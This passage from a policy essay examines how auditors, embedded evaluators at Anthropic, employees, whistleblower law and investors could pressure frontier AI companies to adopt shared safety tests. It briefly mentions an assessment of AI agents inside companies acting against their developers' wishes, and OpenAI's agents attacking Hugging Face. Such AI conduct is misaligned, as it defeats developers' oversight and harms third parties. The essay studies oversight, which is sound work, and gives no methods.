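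Audits also go out of date. If a company changes its filters after an auditor approves a model's protections, the approval may no longer be valid. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

They make eight recommendations:

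- Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for independent checks on the quality of audits.
- Policymakers should create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to revoke accreditation.
- Evaluators should set up an accreditation programme with several grades.
- Policymakers and developers should protect good-faith auditors and safety researchers from legal action.
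- Governments should settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.
- Public bodies should require audits when they buy AI.
- Philanthropists, governments and companies should fund the research needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4.
- The leading companies should try out those levels early.

Several of the authors work for evaluators that would gain business from this plan, including METR and Apollo Research, though these evaluators also have much of the relevant experience.

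Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for auditing in this sense. An accountant can check a company's profits because there are rules for calculating them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can work out standards by arguing over it. In response to a similar argument, Brundage and colleagues say that many details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. The disagreement matters most for the risk of losing control of AI, because an auditor can already check simpler claims, such as how many days an evaluator had for testing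 or whether a filter was switched on.

### How outsiders have examined recent models

Government testers have had some of the better access. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with its hacking filters off. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters. The companies also shared design details and known weaknesses, which helped the testers choose where to attack.

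Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Some evaluators publish full reports, while a company's own safety document may mention only the evaluators' results. NPR also found that there is no standard for what such reports must include.

METR has moved from testing finished models towards examining how companies use them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

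### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The first of his three steps was for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for verifying that companies slow down as promised, since much of the work they would have to slow happens out of public view. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

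Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI also backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

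A team of six METR employees followed in October. They received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. In return, the team must not share its work with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

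Anthropic is giving evaluators different rights at each of three tiers. At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is at this tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is at the highest tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. At the upper two tiers, Anthropic can remove certain narrow kinds of information from a report but cannot veto the findings, and the evaluator can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

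An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows how such redactions work in practice. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Although the work began before the September pledge and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluations, it raised the same conflict between secrecy and evidence.

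METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a company makes faster progress. Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which is the situation Cotra warned about. They do at least know how much is missing, which they could not have learned from a report Anthropic wrote alone.

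### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

An evaluator can lose independence through money, access or personal ties. More than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions in a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its payment should not depend on what it finds.

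Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business because it also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. It justified this by the urgency of the work, but said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture is free to evaluate other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees, but would also give it more commercial relationships to protect.

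METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Relying on donations protects METR's income if it angers a company, but limits its size. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, forty times what METR requested for each line. The sums cover different work, but they show how much easier it is to expand evaluation with company money.

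Critics of METR focus on its access and personal ties. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It has also said that working with non-public models and using company products for free give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Banks cannot send away the supervisors whom regulators place inside them, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors. Anthropic itself calls the comparison imperfect.

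METR answers that it controls its own research methods, publishes its conflicts of interest and has a policy for managing them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people with it will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, a rule against all personal ties could leave the work to people who understand it less well.

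The size of the embedded team is a separate problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people may find serious problems in the parts they examine, even though a lack of reported problems elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none.

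The companies also choose their evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they "have all the bargaining power". A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can give it shorter notice of the next model, allow it fewer days or invite someone else. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible in its talks with METR. An evaluator that has the right to publish its findings may still not get access to the next model.

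### Proposed remedies

Pooled funding would separate an evaluator's income from the company it examines. Suppose six companies each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and an independent board awards the work. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report about one of the companies can still receive money from the fund. But if membership is voluntary, that company can leave and reduce the budget by a sixth, so evaluators would still have some reason to soften their reports.

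Accreditation by an industry or public body would exclude unqualified evaluators and those with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company could still choose the most lenient accredited evaluator. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five accredited evaluators has an independent 60 per cent chance of reporting it. If the company knows their habits well enough to predict which would report the fault, it has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6^5) of finding one that would not. If someone else assigns the evaluator at random, the chance that the fault goes unreported is only 40 per cent.

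Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Waiting periods would weaken personal ties between the two, but would temporarily reduce the number of people available to work in a small field.

In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV. Companies could accept these terms without creating a new institution. An engineer with a job offer could ask whether the company accepts them, which is easier than judging the evaluation itself.

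Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find. Employees and investors could respond to news of a failed check, but no evaluator has the authority to force a company to fix the problem.

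## Pressure from employees

The proposal's fourth premise is that employees push for testing. The people who build the models have more leverage than outside evaluators because a company needs their work and may struggle to replace them.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. AI researchers use exit when they refuse a job offer or resign, and voice when they object inside the company or speak in public. Being able to leave makes their objections more effective, because a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could easily get another job.

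People who leave a company or refuse to join it put more pressure on it when their skills are scarce. Suppose a company wants to hire ten people who can run a very large training run, and half of those it approaches accept, so it needs to make 20 offers. If 30 per cent of the people who would have accepted now refuse because the company does not test for danger, the acceptance rate falls to 35 per cent and the company needs about 29 offers. It can make the nine extra offers with little trouble if a thousand people have the skill, but if only 25 do, it runs out of candidates after eight or nine hires.

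### A question that a candidate can ask

Many engineers have only a general worry about AI, which a company can answer with vague assurances. Shared tests let job candidates ask something more precise, such as whether the company runs the tests and what happens if a model fails. A company that runs them can name the threshold, the person who decides, and how long the last failure delayed a release. Candidates can then ask a competitor the same questions and compare the answers.

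The question also has more effect when several candidates ask it. If five candidates ask about the same test and then turn down a company, its recruiters can report that they lost five hires because the company doesn't run it. The recruiters might see the decisions as unrelated if each candidate had a different worry.

Managers can act on a precise complaint more easily than a vague one. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and a manager who agreed with it would still not know what to change.

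William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, says the first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework, written in 2023, defined a Critical level of risk but did not say whether OpenAI would release a system that reached it. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the High or Critical level unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company added one. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive still made the final decision and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

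The staff in this case could see named levels and asked what would follow from a bad result, which is how a test is meant to help under the proposal. The link between level and response also lasted, since OpenAI's policy still required additional safeguards when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in 2026. But the account of the staff's objections comes from one participant, and they were objecting to a draft that OpenAI had not yet published, which is a smaller sacrifice for a company to change than delaying a finished model.

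### What employees have asked for

In the best-known staff campaigns and resignations, employees did not ask companies to adopt a shared set of tests for dangerous AI systems. Joe Benton came closest when he left Anthropic in 2026.

| Case | Who took part | Main request | Shared tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 employees | An end to military AI work | No |
| OpenAI's leadership crisis, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | The return of Sam Altman | No |
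| OpenAI's draft framework, 2023 | Saunders and several colleagues | No release of models at dangerous levels | No, but a consequence for OpenAI's own tests |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Freedom to report and criticise risks | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 employees at launch | US government support for tools to pace AI | No, though such tools could include tests |
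| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One researcher | Different conditions for building advanced AI | No |
| Benton's resignation, August 2026 | One researcher | Minimum standards for safety policies, with independent checks | Partly |

These cases are therefore evidence about how much power staff have, and only indirectly about whether they would use it for tests.

### Google and Project Maven

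In early 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department to analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them, just under 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

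Google could grant the request at little cost. The contract was initially worth about $9 million, according to press reports, when Google's revenue exceeded $100 billion a year, although Google had hoped for more military work later. The request was also yes-or-no, so staff could easily see whether Google had complied.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, about six and a half years after making it. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, defended the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. Karnofsky had used this pledge as his example of a promise that a company would find hard to abandon. Employees had won the pledge, but they did not prevent Google from dropping it. They may have had less power by then. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-in protests against a cloud computing contract with Israel.

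### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Most of the board members left, and Altman still runs the company in 2026.

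This is the industry's clearest demonstration of staff power, and it worked against the people meant to restrain the company. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises reporting by The Atlantic, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Shortly before his removal, Altman had seemingly been trying to get around safety processes to save time. The board had also found a breach of the rules of OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board.

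The board explained little of this to staff, so the signatories were not knowingly choosing faster releases over safety checks. They also had a financial interest in the outcome, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The case shows that researchers can force a company to meet their demands within a week when nearly all of them agree and have jobs available elsewhere. No campaign for safer development has had that level of agreement or jobs waiting for its supporters.

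### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Resigning puts more pressure on a company if the person who leaves can say why. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. An employee paid $500,000 a year who held $2 million in shares could lose the equivalent of four years' pay by giving a critical interview. The agreements also forbade those who signed from mentioning them, so current staff did not know why former colleagues were silent.

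Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, and the news site Vox revealed the practice in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. According to Saunders, it did so only under significant pressure from inside and outside. Saunders had planned to leave fairly quietly, but the agreements destroyed his remaining trust.

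In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from doing so. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

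The companies did not adopt the four principles as a group. OpenAI had already withdrawn its agreements before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. The change has lasted well enough for people to resign publicly in 2026. The letter did not discuss tests, but a norm of testing needs the freedom its signatories asked for, because employees can't warn the next job candidate about a failed test if they aren't allowed to mention it.

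### Pacing the Frontier

The largest campaign about AI risk began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support work with other countries on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down, run tests or publish results.

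The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at launch. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, shows that 267 of them were anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by September. Support varied a great deal between companies, according to a count reproduced by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*:

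| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the shares are approximate. The shares also understate the letter's influence, because its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders.

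The signatories' seniority makes the letter weaker evidence of pressure from employees. Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were largely asking the government for something their employers also wanted, and endorsing the letter committed those employers to very little.

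The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, which is closer to Karnofsky's proposal than the letter itself.

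OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes the pauses partly to the letter. The Hugging Face attack was probably the larger cause, since Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It is too early to tell whether the letter will change US policy.

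### The resignations of 2026

People who left AI companies in 2026 had very different complaints, some of which even perfect tests for dangerous AI systems would not have addressed. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation, which Gizmodo covered, came amid a dispute over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

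Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his appeal to researchers still at the companies to "call for different conditions". He did not say which conditions, though he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

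Coxon's resignation then prompted two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, to publicly support parts of his warning while still employed there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, partly because chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei published his plan for embedded evaluators that week. Coxon may have hastened the plan, but Anthropic had already paused some of its riskier training in August.

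In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) asks for safety frameworks that meet minimum standards and for independent assessments to verify that companies meet them. He had left the team about two weeks earlier to join METR. Minimum standards would presumably have to cover tests and thresholds, so his request overlaps with the proposal. But he addressed it to the public and did not ask colleagues to refuse work until companies agreed.

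Other former employees doubt that tests or rules are the right target. David Robinson knew OpenAI's tests well because he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its releases. According to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he argued that the industry had to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, and wanted AI companies to adopt the habits of nuclear power and aviation. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

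Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) is more directly sceptical. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August, thinks shared tests of alignment and capability may be too difficult to put into practice because it is getting harder to measure how models fail. Zarkesh sees more promise in OpenAI's decision to publish how well its models predict text during training, which other companies could match. That figure is easier to share than a laboratory trial, but Zarkesh concedes that it is only a very rough guide to the harm a model can cause.

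### Pay and shares

Staff who own shares lose money when a release is delayed. Anthropic was preparing in September to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding could be worth a great deal. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reports similar warnings from a Senate hearing, where Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said that promotions and raises also push employees to release products without enough thought about their effects.

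But shares can also give an employee a reason for caution. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares, and a three-month delay would lower their value by 3 per cent, or $60,000. Releasing the model now risks an incident that would halve the share price and lose her $1 million. If the risk is 4 per cent, her expected loss from the release is $40,000, which is less than she would lose from the delay. At 8 per cent, the expected loss rises to $80,000, and she is better off with the delay. A failed test could raise her estimate of the risk from 4 to 8 per cent. Her shares would still give her no reason to care about harm that doesn't affect their price.

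Wealth also makes it easier to leave. Most people who resign over safety do so after years of work, when they presumably own their shares outright. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its equity, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that equity made his warning more credible, but a norm cannot depend on many people doing the same.

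### When the worried leave

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes an organisation's best critics. OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who left, including Schulman. Saunders writes that those who left include many or all of the people who argued alongside him against releasing Critical systems.

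Some of the researchers who left joined a competitor. Leike, for example, works at Anthropic, where the share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was about three times as high as at OpenAI. Suppose two companies each have 20 researchers who would object to skipping a test. If all 20 at the second company move to the first, the industry has as many objectors as before, but the second company has none left, and losing them puts pressure on it only if it has trouble replacing them.

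The loss is smaller when people leave for work that keeps up the pressure, as Benton did. Those who stay may also be concerned. Marks wrote that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned than junior ones.

Concerned employees may still not press their company to slow down, because of what Hirschman called loyalty. Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their company is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise on safety easier to justify. Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic. On this view, the employees who care most about safety could be the least willing to accept a delay that might lose the company its lead. A test that competitors also run would weaken this justification, because a company that stopped after failing it would no longer be stopping alone.

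### What staff can see

Employees can only react to results they know about. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The company may not have done so, but a researcher who spends four months training models would not necessarily hear how it handled a bad test result.

Even if only a few employees know that their company hid a failed test, any one of them could report it. If ten know, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If only three know, the chance is 27 per cent, so a company with something to hide has a reason to restrict access to test results. A shared standard could require companies to tell all their staff the test score, the threshold and the company's decision, none of which would reveal much about how a model works.

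### Hiring people who do not mind

A start-up can try to avoid this pressure by hiring people who are indifferent to testing. Suppose 1,000 people have the skills it needs, and 700 of them refuse to work for a company without tests. That leaves 300, ten times as many as a company of thirty needs. Thezvi notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing from the signatories of the July letter, so some existing companies may already employ few people who would object.

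The pressure works better if a company needs a few rare specialists to build a leading model rather than a competent one. For example, ten people might know how to run the largest training runs, and the start-up might need two of them. If seven of the ten insist on tests, it has to recruit two of the remaining three, who probably have other offers. Nobody has measured how many specialists would insist. Only 4 per cent of staff signed a letter that their employers endorsed, which is not encouraging, although signing a public letter is a different decision from choosing between two job offers.

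### Whistleblower protection

The most specific legal protection for AI staff is in California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the bill or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to fix the problem. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

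The whistleblower protections in California's Senate Bill 53 cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to see a hidden test result is probably not covered. She may have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so ignoring a published threshold could count as such a breach. If the company follows its policy but she thinks the threshold is reckless, she has no breach to report.

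Neither law gives employees a general right to go to the press, which the 2024 letter called for as a last resort. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and allows people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time. But it too covers only breaches of the law, and most staff at frontier developers work in the United States. A US Senate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI workers nationwide.

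If better protection doubled each employee's chance of reporting a hidden failure from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of three employees who know about it would report it would rise from 27 to 49 per cent. The law can punish an employer for dismissing a whistleblower, but it gives her much less protection against a competitor that quietly decides not to hire her. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a researcher who reports one of them may greatly narrow her choice of future employers.

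## Pressure from investors, insurers and customers

A frontier company needs investment long before its models bring in revenue, and later it needs customers, insurance and rented computing power. The proposal's fifth premise is that investors press for testing. Insurers, customers and cloud suppliers could also press for it by making it a condition of their contracts.

| Point of pressure | What a testing clause might require | Who could enforce it |
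|---|---|---|
| Due diligence, the checks before an investment | Test results, thresholds and a plan for a failed test | The investor, by walking away |
| Investment terms | The shared tests before each large training run | The investor, by suing or withholding the next payment |
| Board seats | The board's approval before the company releases a model that failed | The directors, who can replace the chief executive |
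| Shareholder votes | A yearly report on tests and failures | Shareholders, though most such votes in the US are only advisory |
| Stock-market disclosure | Publication of any failed test that matters to investors | The regulator, and shareholders who sue over misleading statements |
| Insurance | Independent tests as a condition of cover | The insurer, by refusing cover or a claim |
| Purchasing | Results for each new version and prompt notice of a failure | The customer, by cancelling |
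| Cloud contracts | Results for the last model before the company rents chips for a much larger one | The supplier, by withholding the chips |

Due diligence ends once the investor pays. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* asks investors to keep monitoring a company for the life of the investment, but they have little leverage if the company already has all the money. Suppose an investor promises $100 million in four equal payments, each conditional on the company running the shared tests. If the company skips the tests after the second payment, the investor can withhold the remaining $50 million. An investor who paid everything at the start can complain or sue, but usually can't demand the money back.

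### Why an investor might want tests

Liability is one reason investors might press for safety tests. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A successful suit would lower the value of the company's shares, and a scandal could embarrass its backers. But the law generally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. An investor who put in $20 million can lose at most that much, whether an accident does $100 million or $10 billion of damage.

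According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could hurt Anthropic's business by bringing a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Investors who own shares across the whole economy have more to lose from such an incident than those who own only AI shares. Suppose a pension fund holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and $99 billion of other investments. Skipping a test would raise the value of the AI shares by $50 million, but add a 1 per cent chance of an incident that cuts the value of everything else by 10 per cent. The expected loss on the other investments is $99 million, which is more than the gain, so the fund should want the test. A venture fund that owns only $1 billion of the AI shares would rather skip it, because its expected loss would be $10 million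 even if the incident made the shares worthless.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

The value of an investment to an investor can be written as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose an investment has an expected return of $50 million and a σ of $100 million. Testing costs $5 million and lowers σ to $80 million. For an investor with a λ of 0.3, testing raises the value from $20 million to $21 million. With a λ of 0.1, it lowers the value from $40 million to $37 million. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low during AI hype cycles. If so, investors would care least about tests when companies find it easiest to raise money.

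Investors' main reasons not to ask for tests are delay and competition from other investors. In the first section's example, a start-up that skipped the tests had to accept worse terms from other investors, which cost its founders the equivalent of $15 million. But if many investors who don't care about tests compete for the same start-up, they will offer better terms until that penalty has almost disappeared.

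### The start-up commitments of 2023

Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (October 2023) described a plan by Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives. Signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make any improvements these showed were needed.

The commitments came out on 14 November, with the US commerce secretary at the launch. They asked start-ups and their investors to secure support for responsible AI inside the organisation, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, "audit and test to ensure product safety", and keep improving. Thirty-five investors signed, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* lists General Catalyst,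 Bain Capital and Lux Capital among them, and calls the commitments "five broad-strokes principles". A longer protocol gave step-by-step instructions for carrying them out, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development*.

The principle on testing doesn't specify which dangers to test for or which results should count as a warning. A company selling a customer-service chatbot could satisfy it by checking that the chatbot doesn't insult anyone. The number of signatories therefore shows that investors will endorse testing in general, but gives little indication of whether they would turn down a promising company over a failed test.

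Even this mild pledge drew some hostility. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an item in the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes people online mocking the signatories and treating their names as a list of investors to avoid. A few jokes don't show that anyone lost a deal, but they illustrate why an investor might hesitate to sign such a pledge before others do.

### OpenAI's investors in November 2023

Investors in OpenAI's commercial arm had no vote when the non-profit board that controlled it dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board. Microsoft also offered to hire OpenAI's staff, which made the staff's threat to resign more credible.

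The investors got what they wanted without any formal power over the board, so investors can press for tests even if they have no board seats or votes. However, the dismissal directly threatened the value of their investment, which a skipped test usually would not do. The board had also given them no clear safety reason for the dismissal. The episode therefore shows how much influence large investors have, but not how they would respond if a board told them that a model had failed a dangerousness test.

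### Tallinn's account of investing in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He later said in an online discussion that his policy was, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. He accepted that it was fair to criticize people who worry about AI for funding it.

His main defence was that well-known AI founders can raise money easily. He thought that if he had declined, Anthropic would have raised about as much from ordinary venture funds, perhaps on better terms. He believed the founders did not want such funds' profit motive to influence their early strategy much. He also expected his donations to matter most if AI advanced quickly, when his shares would be worth most. He conceded that the shares were hard to sell, so the money might come too late if AI advanced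 very fast. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should make them easier to sell.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, declined to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or get involved in work that he thought raised the risk of human extinction, and he worried that owning shares would bias him. Tallinn said that concern about signaling approval had made him hesitate too. He thought it was plausible, but was not sure, that having investors known for their concern about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

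An investor may be able to affect a company's access to talent as well as money. One critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. Those concerns could include the tests the investor expects the company to run. Publishing them would take the investor little effort and would work even if the company could easily find the money elsewhere.

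### Shareholder votes

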